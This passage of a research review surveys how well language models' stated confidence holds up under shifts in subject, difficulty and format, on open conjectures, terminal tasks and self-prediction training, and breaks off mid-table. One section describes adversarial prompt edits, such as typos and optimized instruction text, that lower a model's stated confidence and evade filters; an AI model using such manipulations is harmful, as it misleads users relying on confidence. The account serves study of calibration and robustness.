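Earlier image classifiers had the same problem. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested them on pictures with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew, whichever method was used to estimate confidence. Good calibration on ordinary images did not usually carry over to distorted ones, and temperature scaling helped only while the shift was small. The 2019 results are a poor guide to how large the effect is today, because the networks were tiny by current standards and *Temperature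 Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work in which larger models and more pretraining data tended to improve calibration under shift.

### Subject, difficulty and format

A change of subject can make a well-calibrated model overconfident, as in the earlier chemistry example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a case in which a well-calibrated model instead becomes underconfident, because the frequency of outcomes has changed and its predictions still reflect the old one.

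Questions can get harder within the same subject, as when arithmetic problems gain more digits, and the model then answers fewer of them correctly. A change of format can alter accuracy, confidence or both. Removing the lettered options from a multiple-choice question makes it harder, while translating the instruction for P(True) changes the model's confidence but not its answer.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested changes of language and of task separately. One of its corrections, based on token probability, worked well on familiar data but did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities when the researchers fitted it on one mathematics dataset and applied it to another. They suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement among answers differs between datasets, which is the failure of cues described above.

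Most real distribution shifts change subject, difficulty and format together, so a drop in calibration rarely has one identifiable cause. To isolate the effect of difficulty, a researcher has to hold subject and format fixed.

### Difficulty as a dial

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used a test called LifeEval in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. It was one of six question sets in their study of 11 models, which they preregistered by publishing their analysis plan in advance. Across the six sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

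That average combines large differences in both directions. On science trivia (SciQ), OpenAI's o3 got 98% right and stated 83% confidence. On logic problems from the US law school admission test, Llama-3.1-70B got 38% right and stated 90% confidence. Difficulty also depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the same logic problems right and stated 98% confidence. But the question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, and the researchers decided to compare them by difficulty only after seeing the results. They also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 to 86.

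In LifeEval, every question has the same form. The model learns an American's sex and the age the person has already reached, then guesses the age at death. It also states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability. For a guess k and a margin of r years, it is

p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r.

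S_i is the chance that the person lives from their starting age to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the highest possible p for any guess. A narrower margin makes the question harder, and varying the starting age gives many intermediate levels of difficulty.

From the narrowest margin (one year) to the widest (20 years), the models' average stated confidence rose by only 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the actual probability rose by 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

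Michael and colleagues also calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a slope of about 1 means it hardly adjusts. Models may have memorized the life tables, which would weaken the test, so the last column below gives the share of each model's responses in which another model, acting as judge, found strong evidence of memorization.

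| Model | Average confidence | Actual probability | Slope | Signs of memorized tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 0% |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 | 71.5% |

The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, so these models guessed about equally well and differed mainly in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 stated roughly 80% confidence whatever the margin. Memorization may have helped DeepSeek-R1 and o3, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a low slope with almost no sign of memorization. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the responses with no evidence of memorization.

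*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argued that much of the hard-easy effect in people is a statistical artifact, and this criticism partly applies here. Overconfidence is measured as confidence minus accuracy, so it rises when accuracy on a test is low by chance. LifeEval avoids this problem by calculating the actual probability from the tables.

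Their other main point, about the ends of the scale, still applies to it. If the actual probability is 10%, a stated figure can be at most 10 points too low but up to 90 points too high, so random error in the figures raises the average. When they corrected for both artifacts in their own data on people, the slope fell from 0.63 to 0.20 (sign reversed to match the table above). Some of the LifeEval effect may therefore be noise, but a user who relies on the figure is misled either way.

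LifeEval also makes calibration unusually easy, because the model can judge how hard a question is from the margin stated in it. A question about an obscure treaty includes no comparable information about its difficulty.

### One hundred open conjectures

Research mathematics is a much more extreme shift, since nobody knows the answers in advance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes and curved spaces. They asked the model to list 100 conjectures, half lesser known and half moderately well known, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. On August 12, 2026, the model gave each one a probability of success. It then worked on them until September 1, using web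 search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

The researchers excluded 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, and three did not state a clear true-or-false question. The researchers' wording of the other two left out a condition, and the model's answers relied on that omission, so they did not solve the intended problems.

The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, and the proof-checking program Lean verified all nine solutions. The model's average stated probability of success was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but its actual success rate was 0.103.

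| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

The model was overconfident in every band, with an ECE of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time and far worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by always stating the actual success rate. It still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). The results were similar on all 100 problems, with the excluded ones restored (ECE 0.494, AUROC 0.709).

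Khaitan and colleagues describe the model repeatedly mistaking a plausible reduction for a full proof. The problem it rated at 90%, for example, reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. This fits the account of misleading cues. A promising approach usually solves a textbook exercise, but several have often already failed on an open conjecture, so the same cue is much weaker evidence of success there.

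### Does the selection explain the overconfidence?

The model chose these problems because it rated them highly, and choosing this way can itself produce overconfidence. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people use noisy estimates to choose among options, the chosen options turn out worse than estimated on average, even if the estimates are unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen.

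Suppose a model considers 1,000 open problems and has a 10% chance of solving each. It states 5% for 900 of them and 55% for the other 100, so its average stated chance is 10%, which is correct. If researchers test only those 100, the model solves about 10 and looks overconfident by 45 percentage points, close to the gap in the study.

However, selecting problems by the model's own probabilities cannot make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a model can solve 55% of all the problems it rates at 55%, that remains true after researchers discard every problem rated below 50%. (Humanity's Last Exam is different because its organizers selected questions that models got wrong.) The result therefore shows that this model's probabilities above 50% were far too high on these problems. It doesn't show whether the model is overconfident about open problems in general, because nobody recorded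 the ones it would have rated at 5% or 20%.

The selected problems are the ones that matter to a mathematician who asks a model what to work on. But the request may have inflated the probabilities. If a model could find only 20 suitable conjectures, it would have had to return a short list or fill the list by rating others at 50%, and 42 of the 87 probabilities were between 0.50 and 0.59.

Open problems have also been selected in another way, because they are the ones that earlier attempts failed to solve. Research on people suggests that how questions are selected affects calibration. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of general-knowledge questions that researchers had picked by hand or by unstated methods with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all countries. Average confidence was 0.73 on both, but accuracy was 0.64 on the selected sets and 0.72 on the random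 ones. Difficulty alone did not explain the difference in overconfidence, because among harder sets matched for accuracy, overconfidence was still 0.10 on the selected questions and 0.05 on the random ones.

The evidence that the model can rank open problems is much weaker than the evidence that it is overconfident. Five of the nine solutions came from only two arguments, one settling two related conjectures and the other settling three. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the data, keeping related problems together, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Eight of the nine solved problems also came from the lesser-known half of the list.

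Effort was not fixed either, and the study does not report how many attempts or how much computation each problem received. If the model worked longer on problems it had rated highly, it would have solved more of them, making its ranking look better than it was. But the list included only problems rated 50% or higher, and cutting off part of the scale usually makes ranking look worse. Nine solutions are too few to show whether the ranking was better or worse than it looked. More effort might also have produced more solutions, but matching the stated probabilities would have required about 45 more.

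### Confidence before terminal tasks

Fixed tasks with automatic grading prevent a model from choosing its own test. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three models on tasks in a terminal, where the model types commands to configure software, process data or repair code. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, were small, with 9 billion parameters each. The third, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters and is one of the strongest models with published weights.

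Before attempting each task, the model saw only the instructions and estimated its probability of success. The researchers averaged five estimates per task and compared them with the success rate over up to 32 attempts. They used two task sets, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). The table gives success rates, with overconfidence in percentage points.

| Model | TBLite success | Overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1 success | Overconfidence |
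|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models were more overconfident on the harder set, as the hard-easy effect predicts, but only by two or three points. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points, and its predicted success rate fell by about 22. The models' predictions therefore reflected most of the added difficulty, and most of their overconfidence was already present on the easier set. The effect was much milder than in LifeEval, perhaps because the long list of requirements in a hard terminal task makes its difficulty easy to see.

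The frontier model was the least overconfident, partly because its higher success rate left less room for overconfidence. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can be overconfident by at most 27 percentage points. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B were each overconfident by about half of their possible maximum, and Qwen3.5-9B by about two-thirds.

GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21, against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But even GLM-5.2 would have scored slightly better, about 0.20, by predicting its overall success rate for every task.

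The models predicted their success more accurately on some tasks than on others. On a task involving a login token, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Their predictions probably reflected how the task looked more than what either model could do. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

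The study compared only one frontier model, so it cannot show that larger models are generally better calibrated, and other work gives reason to doubt that they are. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally less overconfident or better at ranking, except within the Claude family.

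Leading models can also be very overconfident when tasks are hard enough. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 demanding software repairs that often required changes to several files. After reviewing finished repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but 35% of its repairs worked. The figures were 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates were also only slightly better than chance at distinguishing repairs that worked from those that failed, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the models had less information. The difference was within the margin of error for each model, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair may draw attention away from how hard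 the task was.

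## Does self-assessment learned on some tasks carry over to others?

Most of the models in the previous section were not specifically trained to predict their own success. Such training works well on questions similar to the training questions. On other tasks, the trained model can usually still rank questions better than chance, but its probabilities are often far from its actual success rate.

### Training a model to predict whether it knows

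Kadavath and colleagues trained their base models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability of getting it right, called P(IK) for "I know". The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share of right answers as the target. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The logarithmic loss on those 30 copies is smallest when the model predicts 20/30, or 0.67.

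The prediction came from a value head, an extra output that the researchers added to the model. It turns the activations at the end of the question into a single probability. They trained the whole model together with this head. They also tried a version in which the model wrote its confidence as a percentage in steps of ten. They hoped that a few worked examples in the prompt would help this version adapt to new tasks, but dropped it after early experiments showed no major gains.

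On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated.

### From trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

In the harder test, the researchers trained P(IK) on trivia alone and applied it to other tasks. For comparison, they trained another version on trivia, arithmetic, the missing-word task Lambada and writing Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K's school math problems. The table gives AUROC and the Brier score for both versions.

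| Tested on | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

When the model trained only on trivia was tested on arithmetic, its ranking held up but its calibration did not. It ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194, against 0.042 for the version that had trained on arithmetic. For example, suppose a model can answer half of the questions, and its P(IK) is 0.4 on each of those and 0.1 on the rest. Its AUROC is 1, but its Brier score is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.185. Someone with a small set of graded arithmetic questions could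 correct such probabilities without retraining the model.

On Lambada, ranking was also poor. P(IK) was low on every question, whether or not the model could answer it. The Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would give.

On untrained tasks, the model's errors were mostly toward underconfidence, whereas the shifts in the previous section mostly produced overconfidence. An unfamiliar task therefore won't necessarily make a model overconfident.

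GSM8K is the only row in which neither version was trained on the task, so it is the best test of whether broader training helps. AUROC clearly improved, from 0.624 to 0.752. The improvement in the Brier score is harder to interpret, because the model failed most of these problems and could score well just by giving all of them a low P(IK). Calibration also improved, but the errors changed direction, from mostly underconfidence in the version trained on trivia to overconfidence in the version trained on four tasks. A developer who had learned from the first version to adjust P(IK) upwards on new tasks would have made the second version's overconfidence worse.

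In newer and better models, too, ranking carries over better than calibration. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on MMLU questions to judge whether answers from eight different models were right. They tested it on TriviaQA against a judge trained on TriviaQA. The AUROCs were almost identical (0.896 and 0.895), but ECE was 0.105 for the MMLU-trained judge and 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained one. Fitting a correction on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 graded answers, reduced the MMLU-trained judge's ECE to 0.031. Both judges saw the answer as well as the question, so their task was closer to P(True) than to P(IK), and perhaps easier to transfer.

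### Stating confidence on shifted arithmetic

Stating confidence in words, the version that Kadavath and colleagues set aside, had worked somewhat better two months earlier in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer. They used 21 kinds of arithmetic task, divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format, and trained on addition and subtraction questions. The target for each question was GPT-3's success rate on its sub-task, so an easy sum could get a low target if most sums of its type were hard for the model. They trained only the confidence and kept GPT-3's original answers.

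One test set contained multiplication, division and related problems, and the other contained questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's accuracy, inferred from the published scores, was about 26% on the training questions, 18% on the multiplication and division set, and 58% on the questions with several right answers.

The table compares stated confidence with three alternatives. The first is the token probability of the answer, with no training. The second closely resembles P(True): it is the probability of the word "True" after the answer, which the researchers trained on graded examples. The third is the constant that scored best on the training questions. Each cell gives the Brier score, then the ECE with equal-count bins.

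| Confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Stated as one of five words | 0.290 / 0.240 | 0.127 / 0.106 |
| Token probability, untrained | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence stays moderately calibrated under a substantial shift, and the left column supports this. The constant was off by 31 percentage points there because it did not change with the higher success rate, while GPT-3's stated confidence was off by about 16. GPT-3 had therefore adjusted for roughly half of the change without seeing any questions of the new type.

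In the right column, stated numbers did no better than the constant, and the untrained token probability beat both forms of stated confidence. Token probability was at a disadvantage in the left column, because a model that could name any of dozens of primes has to divide its probability among them. Its poor score there is therefore weak evidence for stated confidence in general.

Calibration depended heavily on the direction of the shift. Training GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead raised the ECE of its stated numbers on questions with several right answers from 0.164 to 0.407, slightly worse than giving the same number every time. Few sub-tasks in that training set had success rates above 50%, and the trained model seemed to state only numbers that had appeared in its training data. A model trained to state its confidence on hard questions may be unable to express high confidence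 on easy ones.

GPT-3 may have learned only which types of arithmetic problem are hard. To check, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was 0.177, worse than the 0.127 for the confidence GPT-3 expressed in words. On the questions with several right answers, the two were almost equal (0.297 and 0.290). With 50 training examples in its prompt, GPT-3 was also nearly as well calibrated as it was after fine-tuning. Fifty examples cannot cover much of arithmetic, so the model probably already had features related to its chance of being right and needed only to learn how to report them.

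All of these results come from short arithmetic questions, and moving between them is a much smaller change than moving from trivia to code. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state confidence on more varied tasks, namely academic multiple-choice questions, GSM8K and TriviaQA. On new GSM8K problems, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, with no real change in accuracy. Calibration and ranking also improved, though less, on medical questions, legal questions and TruthfulQA, none of which appeared in training.

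Steyvers and colleagues also had models judge which of two questions they were more likely to get right, rather than rate a single answer. Training on either task did not reliably improve the other, though training on both together produced broader gains. If both tasks drew on one internal estimate, training on either should have improved the other. The lack of reliable transfer fits the weak agreement that Ghosh and colleagues found between confidence in different formats, and suggests that part of what a model learns is how to produce a particular kind of answer.

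### Self-knowledge or general difficulty?

P(IK) could carry over between tasks because the model has some access to its own knowledge, or because it has learned what hard questions look like. In the second case, P(IK) would be only a forecast that any well-read observer could make.

Adding source material provides some evidence against the simplest form of the second explanation. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised P(IK) on average, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. The model had trained only on questions without source material, so it had not learned this from examples. Any relevant-looking text might have raised P(IK)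 somewhat, but in a related experiment, irrelevant hints for math problems lowered it.

The article test doesn't show that P(IK) reflects a particular model's own knowledge, because an article makes the question easier for every model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and Model B on one pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model's P(IK) on that model's record of right and wrong answers, then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

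| Questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would give higher values to the same row. Instead, each gave higher values to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about six percentage points. Even this small difference could arise without access to internal knowledge. Each model had trained on its own successes and failures, so it could have learned from them that it does badly on, say, sports questions.

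Another experiment rules out that explanation by training both models on the same record. In predicting B's successes, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846, which suggests that B had some useful information about itself. Both starting points gave 0.863 in predicting A's successes. Kadavath and colleagues call the results mixed but encouraging, which seems fair.

Later work has not found much more. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and the unrelated Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama3-70B would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen2.5-72B's were 78.2% accurate. But Llama3-70B gets about 78% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would have done about as well as either model, which makes the comparison less decisive.

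Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Masked by Consensus* why such tests can miss real self-knowledge. They trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether that model, or a different one, would answer correctly. Models of similar size succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that detects whether Llama knows a fact will therefore usually be right about Gemma too, even if the probe uses information found only in Llama. On full test sets, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would answer correctly.

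They then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On TriviaQA, each of four models now predicted its own success better than the best outside model did, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. On MATH, the outside model did as well or slightly better. A plausible reason is that any model can estimate a mathematics problem's difficulty from the problem itself, while the facts a model has retained depend on its own training. The MATH result adds to the doubt about whether Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe detected self-assessment on that dataset.

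So there is some self-knowledge about facts, but it is slight. Most of what these methods predict, an outside model could predict as well.

### Close to the training questions and far from them

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked more closely at what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. As in the 2022 work, each model gave its confidence before answering. They held out whole topics for testing, such as ophthalmology in the medical set.

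Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After fine-tuning, confidence read by a probe had a correlation of 0.73. The change in method probably accounts for some of the rise, since a probe can read information that a model's stated confidence leaves out. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, because confidence that is 20 points too high on every question can correlate perfectly with accuracy.

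Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the right option. The researchers compared it with output consistency, which depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln m

H is the entropy of the probabilities and m is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly, and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives Saturn 97% on the planet question and each of the other three planets 1%. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01, because the answer is Jupiter. If it had given Jupiter the 97%, its accuracy would be 0.97 and its consistency would be the same.

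The models were trained to predict accuracy, yet on held-out topics in science and medicine their confidence followed consistency more closely. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was about right on questions the model reliably answered correctly, a little low on the intermediate ones, and much too high on many of those it reliably answered incorrectly.

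On arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a single digit, and the training questions included single-digit addition and harder multiplication, so the test was much closer to the training data than ophthalmology is to other branches of medicine. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine questions, confidence followed consistency there too.

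They also measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to its nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the closer confidence came to consistency and the less it matched accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation. Distance also varies with subject, and this analysis can't fully separate their effects.

These results suggest that the models learned two things. They learned how often they were right on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer might, which helps little on a new subject. They also learned to gauge how settled they were on an answer, which is possible for any question. This second ability appeared early in training. On science and medicine, further training brought confidence close to accuracy on the training questions but not on the held-out topics, so a developer who checked only the training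 questions would see an improvement that did not carry over.

The probe's position could explain why confidence followed consistency, since consistency may be easy to read at the end of the network, where the model is about to produce its option probabilities. Yax and colleagues repeated the experiments with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but its close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, and the average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

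If confidence far from the training data mostly reflects consistency, errors that a model makes consistently will go undetected. A model can learn a false claim from its training text as thoroughly as a true one, and its confidence in the two would then be similar. Sampling more answers does not help, because nearly all of them will agree. Training of the kind Steyvers and colleagues used may not help either, because they derived their targets from agreement among samples. They adjusted each level of agreement to its observed success rate, which makes the targets correct on average but gives a consistent error the same target as a consistent right answer.

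This would also explain why ranking tends to hold up better than calibration under a shift. On most subjects, the answers a model gives consistently are right more often than its guesses, so consistency still ranks questions usefully. But like the other cues in the previous section, consistency is not enough to predict how often such answers are right on a new subject. Nobody has tested whether P(IK) in 2022 worked this way, and its underconfidence on Lambada must have had some other cause.

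The study has limits that matter for current systems. The models were small and had been compressed to save memory. After training, they could predict their accuracy but no longer answer questions. Most importantly, the models answered without a chain of thought. A model that confidently names Saturn as the planet with the shortest day might answer differently if it first wrote down each planet's rotation period.

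## How does confidence hold up against misleading prompts and pushback?

Besides the question, a prompt may contain typos, irrelevant text or someone's opinion, and in a conversation the user may object to the model's last answer. Harmless rewording doesn't change the chance of a right answer, so it shouldn't change the model's confidence, even if someone chose the wording to lower that confidence. Irrelevant material shouldn't change it either, unless it makes the model fail more often. An argument or a second opinion is evidence, and confidence should change only as much as that evidence warrants.

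### Good, wrong and irrelevant hints

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK), the model's forecast of its own success, by adding hints to GSM8K's school math problems. P(IK) generally rose as the hints revealed more of a correct solution. Wrong hints produced lower values than good ones but still partly misled the model. This test was demanding because the wrong hints were chains of thought in which the 52-billion-parameter model had itself reached a wrong answer, and models have trouble detecting their own mistakes.

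Hints taken from other problems lowered P(IK), the model's predicted probability of answering correctly. Whether this drop was an error depends on how the hints affected accuracy, since P(IK) should fall if they made the model more likely to answer incorrectly.

### Attacks on stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower the confidence that Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo stated on TruthfulQA, medical exam questions, and yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Some attacks made small changes to the wording, such as typos and synonyms, while others added text to the model's instructions.

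The paper reports cuts in average confidence of up to 30%, but that figure comes from a single setting, in which Llama-3-8B's average fell by 29.5 percentage points. Changing the wording of questions typically lowered the average by about 4 to 8 points, and smaller checks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B gave similar results. These averages include many answers whose confidence did not fall. Where it did, the drop was about 20 points.

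The attacks also changed many answers, but not always because they targeted confidence. Adding random words to Llama-3-8B's instructions as a control changed 45% of its right answers, compared with 56% for text optimized to lower confidence. The random words lowered average stated confidence by only 0.3 points, while the optimized text lowered it by 10.3.

Stable confidence can be as misleading as confidence that shifts. On a set of film reviews altered without the aim of affecting confidence, accuracy fell but stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. In another test, Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions, starting with the most important. Even with most of the question gone, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level, although nobody could reliably answer what was left.

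Defences mostly failed. Rewording prompts or making small random changes to them altered the stated confidence on ordinary prompts as well as attacked ones. Filters let most attacked prompts through.

All of these attacks aimed to lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu point out that attacks can't raise it as much, because the models already state high figures. But raising confidence in a wrong answer would usually harm a user more. The models are also several generations old, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to current systems.

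### Using distraction to measure confidence

If a model abandons an answer easily, the answer may have been weak to begin with. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, turn this idea into a correction for confidence. Suppose a model answers "Saturn" to the planet question with confidence 0.9. CaliDist asks again with a misleading hint in favor of each other option, such as a claim that an expert chose Mars. It then calculates two quantities:

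- μ measures how often the model switches, with each switch weighted by the model's confidence in its new answer.
- δ is the gap between the original confidence and the average confidence under the hints.

The method combines them into a reliability score and scales the original confidence accordingly:

λ = (1 − μ) / δ

new confidence = old confidence × 1 / (1 + e^(−β(λ − α)))

The method first rescales λ to run from 0 to 10 and chooses α and β using 200 questions with known answers. The paper's worked examples skip the rescaling and set α = 2 and β = 1. If the model nearly always switches answers and is sure of the new ones (μ = 0.95, δ = 0.05), λ is 1 and its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.24. If it usually keeps its answer but its average confidence drops to 0.4 (μ = 0.1, δ = 0.5), λ is 1.8 and the new confidence is 0.41. A model that barely reacts keeps its confidence near 0.9. The multiplier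 never exceeds 1, so the method can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

The table gives average results for stated confidence. It uses the version of CaliDist with the lowest ECE, which inserts the misleading hint into the question or an answer option. The averages cover five tests for the two small models and three for the others.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
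|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.246 | 0.230 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.229 | 0.128 | 0.291 | 0.234 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.119 | 0.109 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.162 | 0.159 |

The two small models improved substantially, but the other two barely did. The comparison also favors CaliDist because the "before" figures are uncorrected, and almost any correction fitted to 200 graded answers would have reduced the ECE of a badly overconfident model.

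The better evidence that distractions help identify wrong answers comes from how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. For Qwen3 8B, CaliDist raised the AUROC of token probability on all four tests reported, from a range of 0.54 to 0.70 to a range of 0.64 to 0.78. Agreement among 15 sampled answers had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.54 across the variants tested. A misleading hint may expose some mistakes that resampling misses because the model makes them consistently.

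CaliDist also held up fairly well under a modest distribution shift. With α and β chosen on easier tasks, it still outperformed uncorrected confidence on harder ones.

### What a rational updater would do

A change of mind is not an error in itself. To judge one, a researcher needs to know how confident the model was beforehand and how good the new evidence is. Suppose a model has confidence c in its answer to a two-option question, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its first answer should become

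c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a].

If the model's confidence c is 0.8 and the adviser's accuracy a is 0.7, confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.63, when the adviser disagrees. If the adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 0.56 / 0.62, or 0.90. An adviser who is right half the time should change nothing. The model should switch answers only if a is greater than c. The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. If both tend to make the same mistakes, agreement should count for less.

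Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared models with this standard. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. In a second prompt, they gave it the answer of a fictitious language model and that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, both of which they could set freely. This prompt either showed Gemma its own first answer or hid it. They measured Gemma's confidence by its token probabilities, corrected by temperature scaling.

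The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the rational level.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
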